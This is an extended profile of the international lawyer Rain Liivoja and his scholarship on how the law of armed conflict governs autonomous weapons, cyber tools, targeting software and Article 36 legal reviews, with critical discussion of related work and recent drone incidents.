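# Rain Liivoja on law and autonomous military technology

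## Rain Liivoja's career and his account of how the law of war changes

Rain Liivoja is a professor of international law at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, Australia. He studies how the rules on the conduct of war apply to new military technology, especially weapons and software that act without a person directing each step. Lawyers call these rules international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict or the law of war.

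Liivoja studies whether rules that states wrote with human soldiers in mind can govern machines that pick their own targets. Much of the public argument about military AI assumes an answer to that question. He has worked on it as a scholar, as an adviser to Australian ministries and as a regular participant in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. He thinks lawyers who debate whether technology has outpaced the law seldom look at how well the law applied to earlier technologies.

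### From Tartu to Brisbane

Liivoja earned his first law degree at the University of Tartu in Estonia in 2003 and his doctorate at the University of Helsinki in 2011, according to Branco Weiss Fellowship's *Rain Liivoja*. His author page at The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, lists his later posts: research fellowships and then a senior lectureship at the University of Melbourne from 2011 to 2017, an associate professorship at the University of Queensland from 2018, and a full professorship there from 2023. He is also the law school's Deputy Dean for research, according to his staff profile, University of Queensland's *Professor Rain Liivoja*.

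Liivoja worked on other subjects before AI. His book *Criminal Jurisdiction over Armed Forces Abroad* (2017) deals with who may try soldiers for crimes they commit overseas. From 2014 to 2019 he held a Branco Weiss Fellowship for research on military bioscience, meaning techniques that enhance or degrade what a soldier's body and mind can do. He planned the project in an order characteristic of his work. He would first map the existing law, then find the techniques likely to strain it, then ask whether each technique breaks a rule or only blurs who is responsible for obeying it, and finally turn to proposals for amending the law. The project's output included a 2018 article with Luke Chircop on whether an enhanced soldier counts as a weapon, a means or a method of warfare. He later co-edited a book on autonomous cyber capabilities.

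### The research group and its defence funding

At Queensland, Liivoja led a research group called Law and the Future of War. The group studies how law "constrains, enables or ignores" technological change in security matters, with a focus on autonomous functions in military platforms and weapons, according to University of Queensland's *Law and the Future of War*. In the publications listed in University of Queensland's *Research Papers*, Simon McKenzie wrote on uncrewed ships, Eve Massingham on uncrewed aircraft, Tim McFarland on how much human intervention an autonomous attack needs, and Brendan Walker-Munro on who is liable when a system does harm. Lauren Sanders and Damian Copeland worked with Liivoja on checking whether weapons are legal. Sanders and McKenzie also made a podcast under the group's name. In the episode Law and the Future of War's *The Law of Armed Conflict and New Technology*,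 McKenzie interviewed Liivoja about the role of pragmatism in the making of IHL.

The Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre funded the group's main programme from January 2019 to June 2024, according to the University of Queensland's *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems*. The Australian government set up the centre with $50 million over seven years to produce trustworthy smart machines for defence. Australian Defence Magazine's *First Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems formed* reported that the centre's first members were the Department of Defence, RMIT University and two defence companies, BAE Systems Australia and DefendTex. Liivoja and Jai Galliott of the University of New South Wales jointly led the $9 million legal and ethical study.

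The funder wanted autonomous systems that armed forces would trust and use, and some of its members stood to sell them. This bears first on the programme's choice of questions. At the launch, Liivoja said in the University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) that the programme aimed to clarify the legal and ethical limits on autonomous systems and to find ways in which autonomy can improve compliance with the law. He added that in some high-risk circumstances such systems "may be more reliable than human decision-makers". In the university's *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems*, he argued that Australia needs to invest in defence technology because a small force has to patrol an enormous territory. Researchers working from these premises have little reason to ask whether states should do without autonomous military systems altogether.

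The funding does not seem to have determined the group's legal conclusions. Walker-Munro, writing within the group, argued for civil liability for autonomous military systems in Australia and explored strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for their manufacturers, work that an arms company would be unlikely to commission. Massingham's Lowy Institute author note, *Eve Massingham*, discloses the government funding and states that the views are her own. That disclaimer proves little by itself, and the liability papers are better evidence of independence. The group also published most of its work in scholarly journals and books, where other lawyers can check the reasoning against the treaties.

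It is unclear whether Liivoja still leads the group. Most likely, it is dormant and its work has moved to the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, of which he is now a Director. Older pages list him as the group's leader, including his entry at The Conversation and an expert page at HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, but his current university profile does not mention the group. The group's page remains online but names no leader, and a longer copy held by the University of Queensland lists no events after September 2022 and no reports after 2024. The institute's *Law and the Future of War* records that the podcast changed publisher from the university to the institute in July 2024, the month after the defence grant ended. By that November, Liivoja was hosting a webinar for the institute, *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapons* (2024), with Copeland and Sanders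 also appearing under its name. The university published the reports of the first two in a series of expert meetings, and the institute published the third.

The institute's stated purpose is to advance law as a means to regional and international security. An older University of Queensland biography lists Liivoja as the institute's Chairperson. Sanders, a fellow director, has some 25 years' experience with the Australian Defence Force, including legal advice on operations in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to ANU National Security College's *Associate Professor Lauren Sanders CSC*. Liivoja also edits the institute's online portal on the legal review of weapons.

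### What IHL asks of an attacker and of a weapon

IHL applies once an armed conflict exists, and it binds both sides regardless of who started the fighting. States make it through treaties and custom. Treaties, such as the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I of 1977, bind the states that join them. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. With narrow exceptions, it binds even states that never signed a treaty on the point. The United States, for instance, has not ratified Additional Protocol I but accepts a number of its rules as custom.

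Three duties govern the conduct of attacks. *Distinction* obliges an attacker to aim only at fighters, military objects and civilians for as long as they take a direct part in the hostilities. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is based on what the attacker expects when deciding to attack, so a commander who reasonably expected little harm has not broken the rule merely because the result was worse. *Precautions* are the feasible steps that reduce civilian harm, such as verifying the target, choosing a less destructive weapon, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling the attack off when the facts change. All three duties depend on the facts at the time, which makes them hard to apply to a machine that somebody switched on earlier.

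Whether a *weapon* is lawful is a separate matter. States may have banned it by treaty, as they have banned chemical weapons. Even without a treaty ban, a weapon is unlawful in itself if it is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, or if nobody can direct it at a specific military target or contain its effects. Additional Protocol I also prohibits means of warfare that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Any other weapon is lawful to possess but can still be used unlawfully. For example, a rifle remains legal even if a soldier commits a crime by shooting a civilian with it. Autonomous weapons mostly raise problems of unlawful use. A system that can safely engage warships on an empty sea might be impossible to use lawfully in a town.

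### The 2016 handbook and essay

Liivoja published two treatments of technology and IHL in 2016. One was a chapter, "Emerging technologies of warfare", which he wrote with Kobi Leins and Tim McCormack for the *Routledge Handbook of the Law of Armed Conflict*, a volume that he and McCormack edited. The University of Queensland publication list places it at pages 603 to 622, directly before a chapter on private military and security companies. New technology thus appears in the handbook as one topic within the general law, next to other developments that complicate it. (A similarly titled book, the *Routledge Handbook of War, Law and Technology*, has different editors.)

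The other was an essay, *Technological change and the evolution of the law of war*, published online in October 2016 in an issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross* dated 2015. Liivoja starts with the many calls at the time for new rules. Commentators wanted a Geneva Convention for cyberwar, campaigners wanted a ban on armed drones, and AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. International lawyers had responded by testing whether the existing law was adequate. Liivoja objects that they had mostly not studied how that law came to be as it is, whether because of technological change or in spite of it.

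Liivoja draws here on Kieran Tranter, a legal scholar who argued in 2011 that legal writing about technology follows a template. A typical article introduces a device, identifies a gap in the law and ends by calling for rules. Specialisation makes the habit worse. Cyber warfare had its own journals by 2016, and Liivoja could point to only occasional work, such as an article by Michael Schmitt, that treated the different technologies together.

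The first of two obstacles to doing better is that IHL scholars have engaged so little with their own history and have kept alive what Liivoja calls an "origin myth". In this account, the law of war begins in the 1860s with the Lieber Code that the Union army issued in the American Civil War (1863), the first Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers (1864) and the St Petersburg Declaration against explosive projectiles under 400 grammes (1868). But the Lieber Code itself collected principles from earlier writers, as the legal historian Martti Koskenniemi pointed out. Medieval Europe also had laws of war, and the Church tried to restrict fighting. Liivoja searched Google's database of digitised books for the phrase "humanitarian law" and found that it seems to enter print only in the 1970s. He had argued in a 2012 chapter, "Chivalry without a Horse", that military honour influenced the modern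 rules.

The starting date matters for the argument about technology. A history that begins in the 1860s offers only a handful of cases to learn from, all from an industrial age. One that begins earlier must also account for poison and for the crossbow, which a Church council condemned in 1139 but armies went on using for centuries. Lawyers also need some history to decide whether a treaty rule from 1977 covers a machine from 2026, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires them to take account of how the parties have applied a treaty since they made it, and allows them to consult the record of its drafting.

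The second obstacle is that scholars disagree about how technology affects society and how military technology affects war. The military historian Martin van Creveld held that technology permeates war and governs it. Max Boot, another of Liivoja's sources, organised five centuries of warfare around successive technological revolutions, while the historian Jeremy Black has been sceptical of the idea of a "revolution in military affairs". If van Creveld is right, a change in weapons will sooner or later force a change in the law. If armies instead choose what to adopt and how to use it, the existing rules can help guide that choice, and we can infer little from the arrival of a new device about whether the law must change. Liivoja does not resolve the dispute, but he complains that proposals for regulation tend to assume an answer to it.

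His most instructive example is poison gas. In 1899 states at The Hague renounced projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gases. At Ypres in 1915, German forces instead released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles. States then widened the rule. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of such gases in war by any method, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned their development, production and stockpiling. The Convention defines a chemical weapon largely by the purpose for which somebody holds the chemical, with an annex that lists particular substances. Liivoja connects this history to a debate among technology lawyers over "technology-neutral" rules, which describe an effect or a purpose without specifying a device. The ban on unnecessary suffering is neutral, while the 1980 protocol on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect and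 the rules on how to mark medical aircraft are specific. Specific rules are clear when signed but easy to design around, whereas neutral rules last longer but leave each state to decide, at least in the first instance, what counts as, for example, unnecessary suffering.

Landmines show how long regulation can lag behind a weapon. They existed long before states first restricted them by a dedicated treaty in 1980. States tightened the restrictions in 1996 and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, and nothing about the basic device explains the timing. Drones were also older than the debate of the 2010s suggested. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the view that general rules can cover new technology. When several Western states joined Additional Protocol I, they declared that its new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that any use of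 nuclear weapons must comply with IHL, but could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake.

Liivoja claims only that a more history-conscious analysis would yield some insight, but the record he assembles also supports a more pessimistic reading than his. Chris af Jochnick and Roger Normand, whose 1994 critique he cites as "particularly bleak", argued that states give up the weapons they can do without and that the laws of war then lend legitimacy to the rest. Exploding bullets fit that account well. So, arguably, does the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before any army had come to depend on them. The landmine ban used to be the best counterexample, because armies had relied on mines and more than 150 states renounced them anyway. It is weaker now than in 2016, because in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all close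 to Russia, moved to leave the treaty. If af Jochnick and Normand are right, the time to restrict autonomous weapons was before armies found them useful, and careful study of precedent is not a priority. The chemical weapons treaties give some reason to hope they are wrong, in which case the wording of a rule matters a good deal and a hasty definition could repeat the mistake of 1899.

Not everyone who complains that the law is outdated wants more of it. In his opening pages, Liivoja cites a January 2002 memorandum in which Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, advised President George W. Bush on prisoners from al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Gonzales wrote that a new kind of war had made the Geneva Conventions' limits on questioning prisoners obsolete, and concluded that the United States should not apply them.

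## Using autonomous weapons and cyber tools under existing law

In September 2020, Liivoja and three members of his Queensland group, including Massingham, published a short article called *Are autonomous weapons systems prohibited?* They answer that no rule of international law bans autonomous weapon systems (AWS) as a class, but that IHL forbids many ways of using one. They borrow the US Department of Defense's definition of an AWS as a system that can select and engage targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. The article appeared on the blog of the defence research centre that funded the group, and it takes no side on whether states should adopt a ban.

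### When the law allows an autonomous weapon

A few AWS might fall under the ban on anti-personnel mines or the limits on booby-traps, but no treaty covers the rest. Under the general rules on weapons, a weapon's lawfulness depends on its normal intended use. An indiscriminate weapon is therefore unlawful even if somebody can imagine a harmless way to use it, and a freak accident does not make an otherwise lawful weapon unlawful. Some AWS would fail this test, but autonomy as such does not make all of them fail it.

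The article briefly discusses the Martens Clause, a passage in many IHL treaties that protects people under "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule exists. Human Rights Watch has relied heavily on this clause to argue for a ban. Liivoja and colleagues think it has had limited relevance to weapons since 1977, when the general rules on weapons were written into Additional Protocol I. This is the weakest step in their argument. The Protocol repeats the clause in its first article, which would be odd if the new rules had made it redundant, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice described it as an effective way of dealing with fast-changing military technology. Still, no international court has outlawed a weapon on the basis of the clause alone, so their conclusion probably holds.

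The three duties in attack bind the people who use an AWS and the state that equips them, not the machine. A soldier with a bayonet has little trouble complying because the result is in plain view. Anyone who uses a complicated weapon relies on it to behave normally, so the article argues that they must be reasonably confident about how it will operate before deploying it.

IHL has never fixed how confident a commander must be about what a weapon will do. Liivoja and colleagues suggest the standard of the "reasonable military commander", which lawyers already use for proportionality. In their artillery example, a commander who fires a tried and tested shell at a verified target far from civilians is not responsible if the shell misfires and kills civilians. But armies have fired millions of shells and know roughly how often they go astray. The user of a machine that recognises targets from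 patterns in its training data may have no comparable figure for the terrain, weather and decoys it will encounter. Liivoja and colleagues accept that some AWS may be so unpredictable that nobody could ever use them lawfully, though this can only be determined system by system.

The authors cite Aegis, the combat system on many American and allied warships, as proof that users can reach the necessary understanding. Its history is less reassuring than they suggest. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew made the decision to fire, and the system's data correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing. The case is therefore weak evidence against automation, but it shows that trained people can misunderstand a well-tested system under pressure.

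The article's example is a land-based AWS that identifies armed vehicles but cannot clearly identify people. Its use is unproblematic in a patrolled zone without civilians. The commander could also use it, with suitable settings, in farmland with many soldiers and farmers who carry guns against predators. Its use is legally doubtful in a dense city with much crime and unrest, because of the risk to civilians. The example assumes that the commander understands the system, but gaining that understanding will often be the hardest part in practice.

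### An illustration: searching for radars

The same reasoning can be applied to a weapon closer to those now in service. In a 2026 paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, notes that armed forces already use AWS against radars, missiles and warships, generally where there are no civilians. Suppose a commander sends out a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its sensor finds a target and then dives onto it. It will search a 10 km by 10 km area for air-defence radars for two hours, and nobody will approve the final strike.

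To comply with the rule of *distinction*, the commander must know what the sensor responds to and what else in the area could set it off. Suppose two civilian transmitters, at an airfield and a weather station, emit signals similar to the target's, and tests put the chance of the munition attacking such a transmitter at 1 in 100. If it comes across both, the chance of a wrongful strike is about 2%. The law does not specify whether 2% is low enough. But if the commander knows where the airfield is and can program the munition to avoid it, the law requires doing so, however small the risk.

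*Proportionality* is harder, because the commander does not know which radar the munition will find, or when. The commander needs grounds to expect that a strike on any radar the munition is likely to find would not cause excessive civilian harm, even if the average radar stands in an empty field. If a mobile radar might park beside a village school, the commander lacks those grounds unless the munition can detect people nearby or is programmed to avoid the village. The military advantage of a strike can also change, since a radar that threatens tonight's air raid matters less once the aircraft are home.

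Most *precautions* come before launch, such as checking the intelligence, limiting the area where the munition can operate, choosing a time when few civilians are nearby, and fitting a smaller warhead. If a radio link is feasible, somebody should monitor the attack and call it off if circumstances change. If the enemy is likely to jam the link, the commander must know what the munition does when it loses contact.

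Enlarging the area to 20 km by 20 km gives the commander four times as much ground to study. At the same density, it holds eight civilian transmitters, and the chance of a wrongful strike rises to about 8%. A longer search creates a different problem, because the commander's information goes out of date. A lorry at 40 km/h crosses the original area in 15 minutes, so even for a two-hour search the commander cannot rely on a picture taken at launch and needs to know how people normally move there. An eight-hour search might begin during a curfew and end when farmers are in the fields.

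### Constant care outside attacks

The three duties concern attacks, but most of what armed forces do is not an attack. In *Machine autonomy and the constant care obligation* (2018), a post on an ICRC blog, the American law professor Chris Jenks and Liivoja discuss a broader rule. Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I requires parties to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in military operations. Jenks and Liivoja argue that this rule is binding on its own, though some lawyers treat it as a preamble to the detailed precautions that follow. The rule uses the phrase "military operations" where the later paragraphs use "attacks", and the ICRC's commentary interprets the wider phrase as covering any movement or activity of armed forces with a view to combat.

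On this reading, the duty also covers machines that carry no weapons. The British Army, for example, had taken part in a demonstration of driverless supply vehicles. A state must consider the safety of civilians when it designs such a vehicle and when it decides whether to rely on it. Similarly, a drone should be designed not to come down on a house if it loses contact with its operator. Jenks and Liivoja add that if driverless vehicles became less likely to hit civilians than remotely driven ones, a state that had them might arguably have to use them.

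A reader objects in a comment beneath the post that states are more likely to accept a duty to use the equipment they own carefully than a duty to buy better equipment. The authors leave the question of acquisition open, so their position is closer to the reader's than it looks. They also worry that a future treaty could restrict autonomy while Article 57(1) required it. This is less convincing, because the treaty talks concern selecting and engaging targets, and the authors say that navigation does not belong there. A real conflict would arise only if machines became better than people at sparing civilians when choosing targets. Liivoja has entertained that possibility elsewhere, but this post does not argue for it.

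### Who commands an autonomous craft

The duty of constant care governs how a force behaves, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for a machine's behaviour. *Command in the Age of Autonomy* (Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja, 2020) approaches this question through the old requirement that warships and military aircraft have a commander. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, one condition of being a warship is being commanded by a commissioned officer. Customary law has a similar requirement for military aircraft, although any member of the armed forces may command one. The status matters because only these craft may exercise belligerent rights, above all the right to take part in hostilities.

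Diplomats in Geneva have mostly discussed *control*, meaning technical influence over which targets a weapon selects and engages. *Command* is broader and includes authority to give orders and accountability for the orders one gives or fails to give. A commander can exercise it from far away, so a remotely piloted aircraft can be under command. Arguably, so can an aircraft that follows a program written by service members, since their instructions limit everything it does. Australia, New Zealand, Denmark and an influential expert manual on air warfare already count preprogrammed or automated aircraft as military aircraft, but neither the manual nor the states' doctrine explains in detail how such aircraft remain under command.

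A craft that learns from its surroundings is the difficult case. Massingham and colleagues do not say whether it would be enough for an officer to supervise the learning, how much oversight command requires, or at what point a machine has too much autonomy for anyone to command it. They do conclude that past that point, the craft stops being a warship or military aircraft. They ask states to settle the open questions openly, because otherwise the countries that deploy these craft first will settle them by practice.

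The argument puts a legal limit on autonomy without relying on new rules, which is unusual in this debate. But it covers only ships and aircraft, and lawyers would probably class a small drone that destroys itself on impact as a munition instead. It also does little for victims. If a craft loses its status, the state may have acted unlawfully in sending it to fight, but that does not make anyone responsible for a particular death.

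### The accountability gap and the drone attacks in Ukraine

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that often nobody will be held responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, published the article on 13 November, days before states met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. He argues that machine learning makes weapons impossible to predict fully, and that drone swarms spread what the law treats as a single decision across a network. When the enemy jams the radio link, nobody can verify what a drone saw, even afterwards. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably is unlikely to face trial. He wants enforceable duties for states that field such weapons and liability for the companies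 that build them.

He relies on two incidents. In the first, about two years earlier, ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two Russian soldiers. The evidence comes from the manufacturer, Aero Center. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), the company's head, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, described a one-off test in which quadcopters flew to the front and then switched to a mode that attacked any target in a set area. Human pilots later flew over and found "a couple" of dead soldiers, and the company inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them.

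The evidence for the second incident is stronger. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Drawing on reporting by The New York Times, Ruberry (2026) writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and that it flew without any link to them, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering people. He asks who intended those deaths.

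Neither case shows a gap as clearly as he thinks. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to have hit a building on its way to a target that people had chosen, as an ordinary missile could. The legal inquiry would start with that choice. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action, and deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime whether or not the weapon steers itself. Kokhanovskyy said of the area selected at Bakhmut that "we know everything will be dead". If civilians had been there, his statement would give a prosecutor very strong evidence of what the user expected.

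Castellanos-Jankiewicz does not mention Liivoja, but parts of Liivoja's work bear on his argument. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that IHL requires users to be able to predict and explain a weapon's choices fully in advance, while the 2020 article on prohibition says that users need not be certain. The article's reading is better, since Article 57 requires what is feasible. On jamming, however, Castellanos-Jankiewicz identifies a real weakness in the "reasonably confident" standard, because an army that never learns what its drones attacked cannot find out from combat whether its confidence was justified.

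Liivoja and Ann Väljataga, a legal researcher at NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, come closest to a direct reply in their introductory chapter to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). They argue that the decision to use an autonomous system is always a human judgment, for which people can be responsible. They concede that an operator whose system causes unlawful harm will more often have been negligent or reckless than have intended the harm, and that international criminal law does not deal sufficiently with negligence and recklessness. This may concede too much, because the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal read "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I to include recklessness.

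They put more trust in the responsibility of states, which often does not depend on anyone's intent. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable to pay compensation for violations. Getting Russia to pay would be hard, but no harder for autonomous drones than for missiles. Liivoja's own standard still leaves a gap. If a commander was reasonably confident and the machine still killed civilians, there may have been no violation, and then neither the commander nor the state owes anything under IHL. The chapter expresses doubt about how far a state could plead an honest mistake after choosing technology it knew to be unpredictable. Strict liability, which Walker-Munro explored within Liivoja's group, would fill the gap more directly, and it is close to what Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants from manufacturers.

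### When the autonomous system is software

The rest of the 2021 book brings together the debates on autonomous weapons and cyber tools, which lawyers had kept apart. The GGE had avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon, and the drafters of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons left cyber tools out, partly for lack of time. Liivoja and Väljataga define autonomy as the ability to perform a task without real-time interaction with a human operator, which does not require advanced AI. A program that carries out instructions written in advance therefore has some autonomy almost by nature. Autonomy comes in degrees and belongs to particular functions, so a tool may spread by itself but wait for a person before it deletes anything.

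Their main example is Stuxnet, the program that infiltrated an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. It needed human help to get in, but once inside it manipulated data without instructions from its makers. They suggest it was the first highly autonomous weapon, depending on what one counts as a weapon.

The book's chapters cover sovereignty and the ban on intervention in other states' affairs, proportionality and precautions in IHL, the legal review of cyber tools, state responsibility, individual guilt for war crimes, and the responsibility of commanders. In their introduction, Liivoja and Väljataga say that the people and states using a system must comply with the law, so it is backwards to ask whether the system can. If the software cannot make an assessment that the law requires, people must make it in advance, intervene while the software runs, limit the environment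 in which it operates, or combine these. They doubt that the law needs a complete overhaul and think warnings of disaster "have been greatly exaggerated".

Some of those remedies are hard to apply to cyber tools. They are often automated for speed, which would be lost if a person reviewed every step. Limiting the environment they operate in is also difficult. The loitering munition has a fixed search area and limited fuel, whereas a worm can easily copy itself across borders. Stuxnet infected tens of thousands of computers outside the plant but did them little harm, because it was written to sabotage only equipment with a very specific configuration. The user of such a tool has to rely on the conditions written into its code as the safeguard.

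Liivoja and Väljataga also think that defensive tools can cause more legal trouble than offensive ones. An attacker usually builds a tool for one operation, so lawyers can study the target and the likely effects beforehand. An active defence system has to identify a threat, trace its source and perhaps strike back inside somebody else's network. It has to do this in both peace and war, which are governed by different law, and it may have to respond before anyone has worked out which law applies. Covert operations are also easier to hide from courts and parliaments.

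In peacetime, a cyber tool is most likely to violate the duty to respect other states' sovereignty. The chapter counts even accidental violations, which makes responsibility much simpler than under criminal law. But the United Kingdom has maintained since 2018 that sovereignty is a principle and not a separate rule that a cyber operation can violate. If the British view prevailed, responsibility would lose much of that simplicity.

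Weapons with physical effects also contain software. In 2018 the GGE agreed that states developing autonomous weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and false data. Liivoja's journal article with Aleksi Kajander and Maarja Naagel, *Cybersecurity of weapon systems* (2025), covers the relevant legal requirements and technical standards. The commander's loitering munition may also perform worse in the field than in tests because an enemy could feed it false signals.

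### Software that advises

Decision support systems give people information or recommendations but apply no force themselves, so they fall outside the definition of an AWS. According to the University of Queensland, Liivoja and McKenzie presented a paper on the use of these systems in targeting at a conference in Wellington in July 2026. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that the systems raise questions of accountability even though a person still approves each attack. Drawing on Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023, they question the assumption that the software assists human decisions without influencing them.

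Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that commanders must take constant care and exhaust precautions both before and while they weigh proportionality. This gives a more demanding role to the duty that Jenks and Liivoja applied to supply vehicles. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, examines the duty to verify targets, using the example of Lavender, a system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The "reasonably confident" standard fits these cases well. An officer who approves a name from a list needs to know how often the list is wrong, just as the commander needs to know how often the munition mistakes a weather station for a radar. The officer can at least check the name, given enough time and other sources of information.

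## Checking weapons for legality before they are used

Soldiers usually cannot measure the error rates of the autonomous weapons and targeting software they use. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the state has to do this before a system reaches the field and work out what the results mean in law. Lawyers call this procedure a legal review. Much of Liivoja's work since 2023 concerns legal reviews and how far they can handle software that keeps changing.

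### What Article 36 requires

A state that belongs to the Protocol must review any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. It has to determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The word "some" matters most for autonomous weapons, because it lets a reviewer approve a weapon for one setting and rule it out for another. In its 2006 guide to legal reviews, the ICRC advises reviewers to attach such conditions to their approval, so that armed forces can write them into their rules of engagement. Reviewers do not have to foresee every way a soldier might misuse a weapon.

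Article 36 does not specify who should carry out the review. The ICRC infers that each state needs a standing procedure that draws on engineers, doctors and environmental experts as well as lawyers. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, takes the looser view that an official working alone could do the review, or a commander in the field with a legal adviser. But he doubts that people in the field would understand a complex AI system well enough, so the two readings probably lead to much the same practice for AI. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another state's approval.

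A weapon is new if the state is acquiring it for the first time, even if other armies have used it for decades. A *means* of warfare is equipment, other than a weapon, that directly affects a force's ability to attack. A *method* is a general way of using weapons, such as attacking with swarms of drones.

The reviewer applies all the international law that binds the state, starting with treaties on particular weapons and moving on to the general rules. A reviewer in a country that belongs to the landmine treaty must therefore reject an anti-personnel mine that a reviewer elsewhere might correctly approve. Lawyers disagree about which rules a review should cover. Buchan includes human rights law, for example the right to privacy when an army buys software for mass surveillance. Natalia Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, doubts that including it would add to the protection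 IHL already offers.

Nobody outside a state checks the result of its weapons review. When states drafted the Protocol in the 1970s, some proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the idea did not win wide support. States also have no duty to publish their findings, though the ICRC maintains that parties must share their review procedures with one another.

### States outside the Protocol

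More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not. Among non-members, Buchan knows of only two that conduct reviews, the United States and Israel. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". It is hard to prove that the article does reflect customary law when so few of the Protocol's members seem to comply with it.

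Liivoja's main co-author on the subject has been Netta Goussac, a lawyer who also works at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026), they find another basis for the duty in Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions. All states have joined the conventions, and under Article 1 they undertake to "respect and to ensure respect" for the law. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a state that fields military AI without assessing whether its forces can use it lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations.

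Buchan accepts that Common Article 1 requires a review, but thinks the duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, applying only shortly before a weapon enters service and covering only compliance with IHL. Goussac and Liivoja stress how it is wider. Common Article 1 does not mention weapons, let alone new ones, and it continues to apply once a system is in use.

Their argument has a weak point. Common Article 1 refers to the Geneva Conventions themselves, which mostly protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands, whereas the detailed treaty rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I. If a state is not a party to the Protocol, its duty to check weapons against the targeting rules therefore depends on customary law, though this customary duty is easier to establish than a customary version of Article 36. A reluctant state could also reply that good testing and legal advice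 during operations are enough to count as reasonable steps.

### Why learning systems are hard to review

An AWS's behaviour depends far more on its surroundings than an artillery shell's does. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in the rain. The reviewer could still approve it, with a checklist of the conditions in which commanders may use it.

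Testing can support such a checklist only for the conditions the testers tried. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 trials, they can be 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions is below about 1%. To get the same assurance for each combination of six kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, and day or night, they would need 48 sets of trials, or 14,400 trials in all. They still wouldn't know how the system performs on a seventh kind of terrain or against an enemy trying to fool its sensors. Buchan mentions that attackers could alter a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. He adds that a model's good test results may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain why it tells soldiers from civilians.

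The state reviewing a system may not have the results, because the company that built it usually holds the performance data and much of the expertise. Trade secrets, liability and classification can all prevent the company from sharing them with the state.

Some military AI is also outside the wording of Article 36, or only arguably within it. Software that helps a ship navigate is probably not a weapon or a means of warfare. Buchan argues that Lavender and Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, are means of warfare because both inform Israel's choice of what to attack. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review this kind of software at all.

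A review might not have changed much in Gaza. Zena Assaad and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass one, because the problem is how forces use them and how many targets they generate. Buchan would attach conditions on use. For Where's Daddy?, a system that tracks suspected fighters to their homes, he wants reviewers to warn commanders that strikes there may cause excessive civilian harm and to require a careful estimate before each strike. A warning is a weak safeguard when an officer has hundreds of names to get through. To address volume, a reviewer could also set a minimum time for checking each name, or limit how many names one officer may approve in a day.

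### A target-recognition model retrained after approval

Software also changes after the reviewer has approved it. In Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, symposium participants consider an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The army using those weapons responds with a software update, perhaps within hours, which raises the question of whether the updated weapons need a new review.

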